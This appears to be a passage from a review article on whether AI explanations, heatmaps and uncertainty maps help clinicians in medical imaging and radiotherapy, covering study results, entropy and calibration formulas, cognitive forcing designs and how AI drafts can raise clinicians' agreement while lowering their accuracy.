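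They were also much less accurate than the AI. If the AI was right on about 81% of the images they saw, they rejected about a fifth of its correct diagnoses when it gave no explanations. To make up for this and match its accuracy, they would have had to correct about 84% of its errors, but they corrected only 37%.

Some studies can't separate the effect of the explanation from other effects. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists read CT images first without and then with Grad-CAM heatmaps. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and they read about 25% faster. But people are likely to be faster and more accurate the second time they see a scan. A heatmap also marks where the network has detected a possible tumour, which may help radiologists even if it doesn't explain the detection.

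### What two reviews counted

In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Thirty-four of the studies explicitly measured how the explanations affected decisions. Ud Din and colleagues classified the effect as positive in 23 of these, mixed in 6, absent in 4 and negative in 1.

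The review's 23 successes include the neurosurgeons, who improved from 82.5% to 88.5% with the AI and the saliency map together. According to the same review, the map itself added no significant improvement. The result still counts as a success because the review accepted studies that compared explained AI with no AI at all. An unknown number of the 23 successes are therefore due mainly to the AI's predictions rather than its explanations.

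About two thirds of the studies also had ten or fewer clinicians, and Ud Din and colleagues rated 31 of the 51 at high risk of bias, partly because they were small. They describe the effect on clinicians' diagnoses for three of the eight studies they rated at low risk, and none of the three found that explanations made clinicians more accurate. One is the neurosurgery study. In another, 28 clinicians assessed possible breast cancers and became less accurate as the explanations became more detailed. In the third, 45 physicians in a working emergency department were given an AI with Grad-CAM heatmaps and did not change their diagnoses in response to it.

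In *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 studies, each with at least 30 health professionals. Thirteen measured how explanations affected performance by comparing explained AI with unexplained AI. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found that explanations made performance worse.

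This count is the better guide of the two, although it doesn't measure the size of the effects. The experiment with deliberately biased models is one of the six counted as showing no effect, but its estimates slightly favoured explanations, and a small true benefit would produce similar results. The counts are also limited evidence about daily practice, because only two of the 45 studies took place in real clinical settings, and 12 used simulated AI whose advice the researchers had written or chosen.

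Jackson and colleagues also found studies in which explanations changed the two shares in the formula. In two studies, clinicians accepted more of the AI's correct advice when it came with an explanation, and in three, explanations made them more likely to follow incorrect advice. An explanation that has both effects can raise or lower joint accuracy depending on how often the AI is right, which may be one reason the results conflict.

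### Experiments in which heatmaps helped

The strongest positive evidence comes from *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024), which reports two preregistered experiments. In one, 113 US radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays. In the other, 48 workers at a Siemens factory looked for defects on 200 circuit boards. All participants saw a score from 0 to 100 indicating how likely the image was to be normal, and about half, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap of the suspicious regions. None of them knew how accurate the AI was.

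With heatmaps, the radiologists' balanced accuracy was 4.7 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 8.3) and the workers' was 7.7 points higher (3.3 to 12.0). Neither group took longer. These effects are large, and the comparison is appropriate because participants had the same AI score with or without heatmaps.

Senoner and colleagues also report how often participants followed right advice and overruled wrong advice, so the formula can be applied to their results. The AI was right on 45 of the 50 X-rays and 195 of the 200 boards, as calculated from the published detection rates.

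| | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heatmap | Workers, score only | Workers, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice kept ($a$) | 72.4% | 82.1% | 93.5% | 98.6% |
| Wrong advice corrected ($c$) | 57.7% | 50.8% | 86.4% | 96.9% |
| Joint accuracy from the formula | 70.9% | 79.0% | 93.3% | 98.6% |
| Accuracy of the AI alone | 90.0% | 90.0% | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| Balanced accuracy | 79.1% | 83.8% | 88.6% | 96.3% |
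| Balanced accuracy of the AI alone | 82.2% | 82.2% | 95.6% | 95.6% |

The factory workers beat the AI on both measures. With heatmaps, they kept so much of its correct advice that they needed to correct only 55% of its errors to beat it, and they corrected 97%. The heatmaps increased both the share of correct advice they kept and the share of errors they corrected, as an explanation should.

Senoner and colleagues attribute the benefit of explanations to people following the AI when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. The radiologists improved differently. With heatmaps, their agreement with the AI rose by 9.7 points when its advice was right, but also by 6.9 points when it was wrong. The heatmaps therefore mostly made the radiologists more willing to follow the AI, and only slightly better at judging when to follow it.

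Whether the radiologists did better than the AI depends on how much worse it is to miss a lesion than to raise a false alarm. Their plain accuracy was far lower than the AI's. They found 90% of the lesions, with or without heatmaps, while the AI found only 71%. But they also raised false alarms on about 32% of the normal X-rays with the score alone and 23% with heatmaps, compared with 7% for the AI. Only seven images contained a lesion, so balanced accuracy counts each missed lesion about six times as much as a false alarm, which puts the radiologists slightly ahead when they had heatmaps. That weight is defensible, since a false alarm here might lead to an unnecessary CT scan and a miss might delay treatment for cancer.

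These comparisons with the AI are less certain than the benefit of the heatmaps. The AI made only five errors in each experiment, so a different five could have given quite different values of $c$. Also, no participants worked without AI, so the experiments can't establish complementarity for radiologists or factory workers.

The heatmap gives people more information than the score alone because it shows where the suspected defect is, though Senoner and colleagues say that it contains no more information from the AI's perspective, since the score is the same. The heatmaps may have worked mainly by showing people where to look. A later experiment could test this by giving one group a plain box around the suspicious region, without presenting it as an explanation.

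### Tasks in which the clinician can check the answer

If heatmaps work by showing people where to look, they should help most when an error is hard to find but easy to recognise. This was true of the circuit boards, whose defects included missing and wrong components. Senoner and colleagues also gave the workers a picture of a faultless board for comparison. Once the heatmap had drawn a worker's eye to a spot, the worker could see whether there was a defect, which may be why the workers caught nearly all of the AI's errors.

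Lung lesions are often small and easy to overlook, but a radiologist looking at a highlighted patch may still be unsure whether it is a lesion. Grading a glioma depends even less on finding the tumour. The neurosurgeons could presumably see it without help, and the hard part was judging what its appearance meant. Even a faithful map that points to the tumour is of little use for that judgement.

None of these experiments involved radiotherapy staff, so applying them to radiotherapy is an inference. If the boundary is visible, a contour that strays into the wrong tissue on a few of a hundred slices resembles a defect on a circuit board. A reviewer who knew which slices to look at could probably confirm the error in seconds. But a planner who sees a heatmap of the anatomy that influenced a predicted lung dose has nothing on the scan to compare the prediction with.

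### Expertise and the type of explanation

Results are mixed on whether experts or non-experts benefit more from AI advice. Among the studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, the two groups improved to a similar degree in nine, non-experts improved more in six, and experts improved more in two. Experts generally trusted the AI less and, in two studies, were less likely to follow its wrong advice. They may also have less to gain because they make fewer mistakes for the AI to correct.

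The effect of explanations seems to depend on how much knowledge a person needs to use them. In the melanoma study, clinicians who regularly took part in scientific discussions about dermoscopy (examining skin through a magnifying device) gained more from the explanations. Those who rarely performed dermoscopy did best with the AI's diagnosis alone and lost the most accuracy when explanations were added. The overall correlation with experience was weak, at 0.2, but the pattern makes sense, because an explanation such as "polymorphous vessels" is only useful to someone who can check for the vessels. Recognizing a missing component requires much less knowledge. When Senoner and colleagues repeated the factory task with online workers, heatmaps raised the workers' balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, almost as much as they had raised the factory staff's.

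Ud Din and colleagues put more weight on the type of explanation. They argue that saliency maps and other attributions seldom improve diagnosis in well-controlled studies, and that explanations based on examples or clinical concepts do better because they make clinicians compare alternatives. This is plausible, but the evidence is limited. Showing similar cases raised accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9% in a study of 16 clinicians, and a system that presented arguments for and against a diagnosis improved accuracy in a study of ten. The largest and most rigorous study of example-based explanations had 118 participants, but they were not medical experts.

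The case for explanations built on clinical concepts rests partly on three prostate MRI studies. Two, with ten readers each, tested attribution maps and found either no benefit or poor ratings. The third, with seven readers, reported better scoring with interactive explanations built on clinical concepts, but the studies also differed in other ways. The review leaves out the melanoma study, which also used clinical concepts and had more clinicians than any concept-based study in the review, but found no significant gain in accuracy. This result and the success of heatmaps on circuit boards suggest that the type of explanation matters less than whether it helps with the hard part of the task.

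More detailed explanations don't reliably help people correct errors. Ud Din and colleagues describe an experiment in which 92 radiologists read mammograms. Neither heatmaps nor heatmaps with numerical descriptions reduced the radiologists' reliance on wrong suggestions. Ud Din and colleagues left the experiment out of their main count because researchers had designed the explanations by hand. For the same reason, a better explanation algorithm might not have changed the result.

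### How strong the AI is

When the AI is much more accurate than the clinician, the easiest way to raise joint accuracy is to get the clinician to follow it more. In the melanoma study, the AI was 81% accurate and clinicians were 66% accurate, yet they still rejected much of its correct advice. Jackson and colleagues cite a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which a chatbot did better than physicians on a diagnostic reasoning task, but giving physicians access to it did not improve their performance. An explanation that increases agreement would help when clinicians overrule a more accurate AI too often, as it did with the radiologists, though a department might get the same effect by telling staff how accurate the AI is.

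When clinicians are more accurate than the AI, agreeing with it more often can do harm. Jackson and colleagues quote a 2020 skin cancer study in which Tschandl and colleagues advise experts to ignore the AI or not use it when they are confident in their first diagnosis. This is sensible if the experts' confidence is a good guide to their accuracy, but the advice was about a particular AI, and the opposite could be right for a better one.

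Time pressure can change whether the clinician or the AI is more accurate. In another study that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, a time limit made clinicians less accurate without AI, but those with AI relied on it enough to make up the loss. A radiographer checking contours while the patient lies on the treatment couch is under similar pressure. Relying on the software may usually give better contours than making hurried changes. But when the software misplaces an organ, the patient depends on the radiographer noticing, and none of these experiments shows that an explanation makes that more likely under time pressure.

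## Uncertainty displays and other aids to finding the AI's errors

Heatmaps helped because the factory workers could see for themselves whether the marked spot held a defect. Fok and Weld (2023) argue more generally in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves decisions only if it lets a person check the AI's answer with less effort than redoing the task. They think it hardly matters for a single decision whether the explanation also describes how the AI reached its answer.

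### The argument from checking

Their example is an AI that states whether a maze has a route from the entrance to the exit. Someone who receives only a yes or no has to solve the maze or take the answer on trust. If the AI also draws the route, they can follow it in seconds and need to solve the maze themselves only if the route runs into a wall. The person and the AI can then do better together than either would alone, even if the AI is less accurate than the person.

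The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A person and an AI can do better together than either alone only if the person can tell right answers from wrong ones in individual cases.
2. An account of how the AI reached its answer rarely settles whether the answer is right, because it can reach a wrong answer for a plausible reason and a right one for a bad reason.
3. Evidence about the answer itself can settle this, if the person knows enough to judge the evidence and judging it takes less effort than solving the task.
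4. An explanation therefore helps only if it supplies such evidence.

Fok and Weld support this with 29 published results. In five, the explanation let people check the AI's answer, and all five showed complementarity. In the other 24 it did not, and 21 of those showed no complementarity. The remaining three did, but people also achieved it with only the AI's advice and confidence score. The two groups differ clearly, but Fok and Weld sorted the explanations themselves after the results were known. Only one of the 29 results, on sepsis treatment, came from a clinical task.

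The second premise has exceptions. A map that highlights the treatment couch gives an oncologist good reason to doubt a tumour detector, even though it isn't evidence about the tumour. Fok and Weld accept this but think such blatant faults rarely show up, and an oncologist who sees one still has to read the scan from scratch. The JAMA experiment supports them, since explanations that showed biased models relying on irrelevant features did little to protect clinicians from those models.

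Evidence that people can check is also not always enough, because they have to be able to check the answer too. The melanoma system named features that a dermatologist could look for, but its explanations raised accuracy by less than one percentage point. A dermatologist can confirm that the black dots are there without confirming that the mole is a melanoma.

A short calculation shows how cheap a check has to be. If redoing the task takes $R$ minutes, checking takes $C$ minutes and a share $q$ of outputs fail the check, then checking first takes $C + qR$ minutes on average. That saves time if

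$$C < (1-q)R$$

Drawing the organs by hand takes at least 30 minutes. If the 3.5% of AI contour sets that needed major edits had to be redrawn completely, checking would save time as long as it took less than about 29 minutes. Contour review takes well under that, even without any explanation from the AI. But this calculation assumes that the check finds every error, so a two-second glance at each organ would also count as saving time, even if it missed errors. A useful aid has to help reviewers find more errors in the same time, or the same number in less time.

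### Checking a contour, a dose and an alert

Where the edge of an organ is visible, a reviewer can check a contour against the scan, so an explanation adds little on any one slice. But there may be up to a hundred slices and a dozen organs to check, and an aid that points to likely errors shortens the search. The reviewer can confirm a marked error in seconds, but finding nothing wrong on the marked slices doesn't show that the others are right. Fok and Weld note the same limit for mazes, where a drawn route that hits a wall doesn't prove that no route exists.

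A recommendation to prescribe 54 Gy instead of 50 Gy fails the test. Whether the tumour returns depends partly on things that neither the oncologist nor the AI can observe, so even the patient's outcome would not show which dose was the better choice.

A prediction that a dose is achievable is easier to check than a claim that a plan is the best available. If software predicts that a planner can keep the mean heart dose to 6 Gy, a finished plan that does so proves the prediction right, much as a route drawn through a maze proves that the maze has a way out. Fok and Weld imagine a maze with three exits, in which the AI names the nearest. They expect that a route to that exit alone would not help someone check the answer, but that the shortest routes to all three would. A planner checking whether a plan is the best available would similarly need to see the rival plans.

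The Maastricht prototype is an example of how physicists can check error alerts. When its network classifies the portal images as showing that a tumour has shrunk, the screen displays the planning CT and that day's cone beam CT so the physicist can check. The network never used those scans, so they can't explain its classification, but they are better evidence of whether the tumour has shrunk than a faithful map of the portal image would be. Heising and colleagues tried the prototype only with simulated cases, and it gives physicists no quick way to check the fractions the network doesn't flag.

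### Noise and lack of knowledge

Software can shorten the search for errors by marking where it is most likely to be wrong. Developers must first estimate uncertainty, which comes from two sources.

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data. The scan may be noisy, or the experts who drew the training contours may have disagreed about where the organ ends. Adding more patients of the same kind does not remove this uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, for example when its training data included few patients like the current one. Training on more such patients reduces it. Clinicians interviewed for *Quantifying and visualising uncertainty in deep learning-based segmentation for radiation therapy* (Huet-Dastarac, van Acht and colleagues, 2024) said that contouring software has problems with patients who have a stent or a prosthesis.

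Developers usually estimate the second kind by comparing several answers to the same scan. These answers can come from an ensemble, which is a set of networks trained separately, for instance on different portions of the data. The networks tend to agree where the training data determine the answer and may differ elsewhere.

Monte Carlo dropout gets several answers from one network by running the same scan through it repeatedly, with a random selection of the network's units switched off each time. Van Lente, Pluim and colleagues ran each prostate scan through their network 50 times and averaged the results (*Enhancing online adaptive radiotherapy with uncertainty based segmentation error and out-of-distribution detection*, 2026). Huet-Dastarac and colleagues point out that repeated runs take time, which is a drawback while a patient lies on the couch. Researchers are testing methods that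 need only one run.

### The entropy of a voxel

Entropy turns a probability into a measure of uncertainty. If $p$ is the probability that a voxel belongs to the organ, its entropy in bits is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

At a probability of 0.5, each term is 0.5 and the entropy is 1 bit, the maximum. At 0.95, the terms are about 0.07 and 0.22, so the entropy is about 0.29 bits. The entropy is the same at 0.05, because the network then gives the voxel a 95% probability of being outside the organ.

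The software calculates this for every voxel and colours the scan accordingly. The table gives made-up values for voxels along a line that crosses the edge of an organ. The entropies outside the contour mirror those inside.

| Position | Sharp edge: probability | Sharp edge: entropy | Blurred edge: probability | Blurred edge: entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 mm inside | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
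| 2 mm inside | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| 1 mm inside | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| On the contour | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The entropy on the contour is 1 bit in both cases, because the software draws the line where the probability crosses one half. A bright border is therefore normal, and van Lente and colleagues also found the highest values at the borders in their maps. The width of the bright band is more informative. If the display coloured everything above 0.5 bits, the band would be about 3 mm wide at the sharp edge and more than 6 mm at the blurred one.

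Entropy alone doesn't separate the two sources of uncertainty. Suppose ten networks each give a probability for three voxels.

| Ten networks' probabilities | Average | Entropy of the average | Average of the ten entropies | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Five 0.95, five 0.05 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| All 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |

The first two voxels look identical on an entropy map, but all ten networks give uncertain predictions for the first, while for the second they give confident predictions that disagree. This disagreement suggests that the training data did not determine the answer. Mutual information, in the last column, measures only the disagreement.

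Van Lente and colleagues used mutual information to recognise unfamiliar scans. They trained a network on MRI scans of patients with prostate cancer, then gave it scans of ten healthy volunteers made with a different MRI setting. Its contours became much worse. For the prostate, the Dice score (a measure of overlap with an expert's contour, where 100% is a perfect match) fell from 85.7% to 64.6%. Average mutual information separated the volunteers' scans from the patients' scans without error. That is encouraging, but the two kinds of scan had visibly different contrast, and a stent in an otherwise ordinary scan would be a harder test.

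### Calibration

A probability of 95% is only useful as a number if it matches how often the network is right. A calibrated network is right on about 95% of the voxels to which it gives that confidence. To test this, developers group voxels by stated confidence and plot it against the observed accuracy in each group, producing a reliability diagram. The expected calibration error summarises the gaps:

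$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of voxels in group $b$, and $n$ is the total number of voxels. Suppose a network gives 95% confidence to 800 voxels and is right on 90% of them, and gives 60% confidence to another 200 and is right on 70% of them. The error is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 6 percentage points. The network is overconfident about the first group and underconfident about the second, and both gaps add to the error.

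Good calibration doesn't guarantee a useful display. Software that attached "90%" to every contour and was right on 90% of them would be perfectly calibrated, but a reviewer could not use the figure to decide which ones to check. A poorly calibrated display can still be useful. *Clinical assessment of deep learning-based uncertainty maps in lung cancer segmentation* (Maruccio, Eppinga and colleagues, 2024) found that its network was overconfident, yet the average uncertainty of a tumour contour correlated strongly with a radiation oncologist's opinion of the contour. An oncologist could have used the maps to decide which contours to look at first, but should not have taken the percentages literally. Only one oncologist took part, so the correlation may not hold for others.

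In *Reliability of uncertainty quantification methods*, which covers organs in the head and neck, different ways of getting several answers from a network performed about equally well, but the choice of uncertainty measure calculated from those answers made a significant difference. Entropy was the most reliable measure for individual organs, though reliability varied from organ to organ. A measure that recognises unfamiliar scans well, as mutual information did for van Lente and colleagues, is not necessarily the best for finding a misplaced edge.

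### From a map to a flag

A reviewer who has to read a coloured map on every slice may not save any time. Developers therefore often reduce the map to a single number and set a threshold. In *Application of simultaneous uncertainty quantification and segmentation for oropharyngeal cancer use-case*, the software calculates one uncertainty value per patient and sends the tumour contour to an expert if the value is too high.

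*Trustworthy Medical Segmentation* (2026) tested whether uncertainty could flag individual failing slices in brain tumour scans degraded by artificial noise. The AUC was 0.843, meaning that a randomly chosen failing slice had higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen acceptable one about 84% of the time.

Suppose, for example, that 4 of 100 slices have serious errors, and the threshold flags 3 of them along with 20% of the 96 good slices, or about 19. A reviewer who opens only the flagged slices looks at 22 instead of 100 but misses the fourth error.

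The right threshold depends on how the department will use the flags. Rimez, Lee and Barragan-Montero (2026) object that researchers usually evaluate uncertainty methods without setting a threshold. They propose measuring how many of the contours above a chosen confidence level meet the department's quality standard. This is close to what a department needs to know before it lets staff skip reviewing some contours.

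### Which displays clinicians prefer

Huet-Dastarac and colleagues asked 16 radiation oncologists and radiation therapists at four Dutch and Belgian hospitals to rate ten ways of showing uncertainty. All the hospitals already used contouring software, but most participants had not come across uncertainty estimates before. The table gives the average overall scores, out of 5, for seven of the displays.

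| Display | Score |
|---|---|
| Contour drawn in green where the model is confident and red where it is not | 3.87 |
| One red or green light for the whole organ | 3.23 |
| Contour coloured on a continuous scale | 3.20 |
| Continuous colour map around the contour | 3.11 |
| Red or green light for each slice, with dose lines | 1.79 |
| Percentage for each slice | 1.77 |
| Percentage for the whole organ | 1.73 |

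Many participants said they had a "binary mind". They feared that colleagues would interpret the same percentage differently unless the department agreed on a cut-off. A cut-off, however, turns the percentage back into a red or green light. Several groups suggested combining a light for each organ with a contour that showed where the problem was if the light was red.

They disagreed about adding dose information. Some found it too much to take in, while others wanted it so they could disregard errors that would not affect the treatment, especially when adapting a plan on the day. One suggestion was to keep the light green if correcting an uncertain edge would make no difference to the dose.

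That would require software to know which edges matter for dose, and the size of a contouring error may be a poor guide. In *Automated deep learning segmentation and planning for left-sided breast radiotherapy*, van Acht, Ciobotaru and colleagues hoped to identify the corrections that mattered by correlating geometric measures of contours with measures of dose, but they found no correlation. A narrow uncertain band beside the spinal cord may be harmful even when a wide one far from the beams is not.

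The ratings measure preference, and participants based them only on descriptions and illustrations. Some also discussed the displays with one another while scoring them. Nobody contoured a patient, so the scores can't show which display saves time or helps staff find errors. Users who have a working display do seem to want it. In *Anatomy-Change-Aware Bidirectional Selective State-Space Memory for Clinically Deployed Thoracic Radiotherapy Auto-Contouring* (2026), users turned on the uncertainty view in 88% of the cases they contoured with AI.

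### What oncologists did with an uncertainty map

Rogowski, Svalkvist and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of deep learning model uncertainty on manual corrections to MRI‐based auto‐segmentation*, studied how a map of model uncertainty affected oncologists' corrections to AI contours. Four experienced oncologists in Lund corrected AI contours of the prostate target and the rectum on MRI scans of 35 patients. At least four weeks later, they corrected the same contours again with a coloured map laid over the scan, which showed how much the probabilities from ten networks differed at each voxel.

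| Oncologist | Median time without map | Change with map |
|---|---|---|
| C | 4.5 min | −0.7 min (15%) |
| D | 7.0 min | −1.0 min (14%) |
| E | 6.0 min | −2.0 min (33%) |

The fourth oncologist, B, only estimated the time, at 7 minutes per patient in both rounds.

Rogowski and colleagues expected the oncologists to concentrate on the uncertain regions. For the prostate, the largest change was in the low-uncertainty regions, where the oncologists edited 50% fewer voxels than before. The rectum showed no clear trend. The map seems to have saved time mainly by reassuring the oncologists about the parts it marked as certain.

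That may have been an improvement, because the AI contours were very good, with median Dice scores of 0.97 to 0.99 against the oncologists' corrected versions, and many of the earlier edits may have been unnecessary. But the researchers had not planted any errors, and they compared the final contours only with the AI's version and with each other. The figures would have been similar whether the oncologists had stopped making unnecessary corrections or necessary ones.

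The change also has other possible explanations. All four oncologists worked without the map first, so they may have been faster the second time because they were used to the task. Nobody measured how much an oncologist's edits vary between two attempts under the same conditions.

The oncologists' opinions of the map were again a poor guide to its influence. Oncologist D did not find it helpful, but D's ratings changed the most, and D was less confident in the final contours of both structures. One oncologist worried that inexperienced colleagues might hesitate to correct anything outside the coloured areas.

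### When the software is confident and wrong

An uncertainty map can direct a reviewer towards an error or away from one. In the prostate scans that van Lente and colleagues studied, at least 70% of wrong pixels had an entropy above 0.10 on the scale they used, while at least 97% of correct pixels scored 0.05 or less. Entropy was therefore a good guide overall, but up to 30% of the wrong pixels scored 0.10 or below, close to the values for correct ones. False alarms also occurred. In one scan, the map marked the rectum as highly uncertain although the network had outlined it accurately.

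An ensemble's uncertainty map can miss errors that all its networks share. If everyone who drew the training contours left out the same part of an organ, all ten networks learn to leave it out, and the map shows no uncertainty there. Rogowski and colleagues, whose networks learned from local oncologists' contours, warn that relying on their maps could cause overconfidence at a hospital with a different contouring practice. Their map also showed only disagreement, so a voxel to which all ten networks gave a 50% probability would have had the same colour as one to which all gave 99%.

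Whether a map improves review depends on how much less carefully people look at the unmarked areas. Let $s$ be the share of errors that fall in marked areas. With the map, the reviewer finds a share $f$ of those errors and a share $u$ of the others. Without it, the reviewer finds a share $b$ of all errors. The map helps if

$$sf + (1-s)u > b$$

Suppose a reviewer finds 60% of errors without a map. With one, the reviewer finds 90% of the errors in marked areas but only 20% of those elsewhere. The map helps only if it marks more than 57% of the errors. If it marks 70%, the reviewer finds 69% of all errors. If it marks 50%, the reviewer finds only 55%, fewer than without the map. None of the studies above reports these percentages for radiotherapy reviewers. *Trustworthy Medical Segmentation* calls for experiments with neuroradiologists to test whether flags help them catch errors within a realistic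 time.

Jackson and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Knoery and colleagues in which clinicians read electrocardiograms for signs of a heart attack. Showing clinicians an algorithm's certainty improved their diagnoses overall, but they did worse when the displayed certainty was high. Jackson and colleagues suggest automation bias as a possible cause. They found only one other study of the effect of displaying certainty, a 2024 experiment on chest X-rays by Prinster and colleagues. In that experiment, explanations helped experts when the AI's certainty was low but did not help non-experts.

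Accepting a highly confident output can be reasonable even if it turns out to be wrong. Fok and Weld argue that researchers should judge reliance by whether the AI was expected to do better than the person, because nobody knows at the time whether a particular answer is right. By that standard, someone who is right 60% of the time should defer to an AI that is right 99.999% of the time, even in the rare case where the AI is wrong. But a contour reviewer can also check the scan before deciding whether to accept the output. For an organ beside the tumour, a few seconds of checking may be worthwhile even when the AI is 99% confident.

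### Asking for the clinician's judgement first

Another approach, called cognitive forcing, is to design the interface so that people have to think about a case before they can accept the AI's answer. In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three versions on about 200 online participants, who chose ingredient swaps to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal. One version required a decision before showing the AI's advice, another delayed the advice, and the third showed it only on request.

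These designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing an explanation alone. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most, and the benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking. Fok and Weld also list extra effort, slower decisions and lower satisfaction among the drawbacks of cognitive forcing.

Of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, only one, by Cabitza and colleagues in 2023, compared the order of advice. In that study, however, clinicians performed better when they saw the AI's recommendation before making their own assessment. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the earlier one concerns over-reliance and this one concerns overall performance. People who have already made their own assessment may resist correct advice as well as incorrect advice, which would hurt their performance if the AI is usually right.

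For contours, asking for a first judgement would mean drawing the organs by hand, which would take the half hour that the software saves. A forced delay takes less time, but for someone who reviews 20 patients a week with 15 organs each, a 30-second wait before each organ would total two and a half hours a week. If 3.5% of the contour sets need major edits, that is more than three and a half hours of waiting for every set that needs them. At an adaptive treatment machine, even a few minutes may be too long.

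Restricting the delay to uncertain contours would save most of that time, but it would not help catch errors in contours the AI marks as confident. A department could also apply the delay to a small random sample of those contours.

Plan checking suits this approach better. The physicist already has to review the plan, so recording "acceptable" or "not acceptable" before seeing the AI's verdict takes only a few seconds. It would also give the department the before-and-after judgements it needs to measure reliance. But the physicist would lose the AI's help in deciding where to look first. Cabitza and colleagues' result is also a reason to test the change before adopting it.

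### Evidence for and against each option

In 2023, the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed removing the AI's recommendation. In his approach, called evaluative AI, the software presents evidence for and against each option the person is considering, and the person decides. For example, where a lung tumour meets collapsed lung, the software could show two possible edges of the tumour. For each edge, it could show which features of the CT scan and of a PET scan (a scan of metabolic activity) support it and which count against it.

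Fok and Weld think this may stop people from fixing on the first answer they see, because they have to weigh the alternatives. They regard it as a form of cognitive forcing, with the same demand on mental effort, and suggest that evidence people can easily check would reduce that demand. In the tumour example, the oncologist could check the PET evidence by opening the scan. A list of abstract texture scores for each edge would give the oncologist more to read without making the choice easier.

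Tests on clinicians cover only parts of the proposal. The ten-clinician study tested a system that presented arguments for and against a diagnosis. Jackson and colleagues reviewed another test, a 2022 experiment by Adam and colleagues on emergency decisions. Participants agreed with the AI more often when it told them what to do than when it described the situation neutrally. Leaving out the instruction should therefore reduce over-reliance, though it could also lead clinicians to ignore good advice.

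Radiotherapy staff may not want to choose between alternative contours. When Huet-Dastarac and colleagues asked whether software should offer them, most participants were in favour, but ideally they wanted the software to select the best one automatically, because they said choosing themselves would waste time. That is reasonable for a bladder with a clear edge, but taking a minute to compare two contours is easier to justify at the edge of a tumour, where the choice decides which tissue receives the full dose.

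## Dose, contour and plan decisions with no agreed right answer

An oncologist who chooses between two possible contours for a lung tumour may never learn which was right. If the tumour grows back two years later, the contour may have missed part of it, the dose may have been too low, or the cells may have resisted radiation. If it doesn't grow back, the other contour might have worked as well and spared more lung. Measuring joint accuracy or appropriate reliance requires a known right answer, which many radiotherapy decisions don't have.

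### Four ways to judge a decision

Because these decisions have no agreed right answer, researchers judge them in other ways. Agreement is how closely different clinicians' decisions match, and consistency is how closely one clinician's decisions match when they repeat the task. Adherence means following guidelines, such as a dose limit for the spinal cord. Outcome is what happens to the patient, including tumour control and injuries. Outcome matters most, but it can take years to appear and doesn't show what would have happened with a different decision.

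Even experienced clinicians vary in how they outline the same organ. In *Clinical validation of AI‐assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning* (Arjmandi, Sebzari and colleagues, 2025), two oncologists, each with more than ten years' experience, outlined the prostate by hand in 15 patients and did it again at least two weeks later. The Dice score between an oncologist's two attempts averaged 0.86 for one and 0.83 for the other, and the score between the two oncologists was 0.78.

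Oncologists and physicists in a single department also rated the same treatment plans substantially differently, according to *Variations in Head and Neck Treatment Plan Quality Assessment* (2021). Jafar and Jia note in *Towards human-centric intelligent treatment planning for radiation therapy* (2026) that a physician may reject a plan that meets every guideline because they prefer a different trade-off between organs. Clinicians also approve poor plans without realising it. Jafar and Jia cite an analysis of a prostate cancer trial in which 9.1% of patients had plans with a complication risk 10% higher than necessary.

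### How a shared draft can raise agreement and lower accuracy

AI can make clinicians agree more while making their decisions worse. In a made-up example, the true edge of a tumour is at 0 mm, and three oncologists working alone would draw it at −2, 0 and +2 mm. Software then gives all three a draft at +6 mm, and each settles halfway between their own line and the draft. Their lines are now at +2, +3 and +4 mm, which are closer together but farther from the true edge on average.

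| | Working alone | With the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Oncologist A | −2 mm | +2 mm |
| Oncologist B | 0 mm | +3 mm |
| Oncologist C | +2 mm | +4 mm |
| Widest disagreement | 4 mm | 2 mm |
| Average error | 1.3 mm | 3 mm |

In general, if an oncologist would draw the line at $x_i$ and moves a share $w$ of the way to a draft at $d$, the new line is at

$$x_i' = (1-w)\,x_i + w\,d$$

If each oncologist moves a fraction $w$ of the way towards the same draft, the gap between any two of them shrinks to $(1-w)$ times its original size, wherever the draft is. Greater agreement therefore doesn't show whether the draft was right.

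The result was similar for the two prostate oncologists, who drew contours by hand and, two months later, corrected contours from commercial software. Arjmandi and colleagues compared both sets with reference contours that a radiologist and two oncologists had agreed on.

| Dice score for the prostate | Drawn by hand | Corrected AI contours |
|---|---|---|
| Between the two oncologists | 0.78 | 0.89 |
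| First oncologist and reference | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Second oncologist and reference | 0.83 | 0.80 |

The software's contours scored 0.74 against the reference, so the oncologists' edits improved them, but the edited contours still matched the reference less closely than the ones the oncologists drew by hand. Overlap did not fall in this way for the bladder and the heads of the femurs, which have clearer edges.

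The losses are small, and the reference is only what three people agreed on. Arjmandi and colleagues also suggest that the oncologists may have knowingly accepted the contours as good enough, rather than deferring to the software without noticing.

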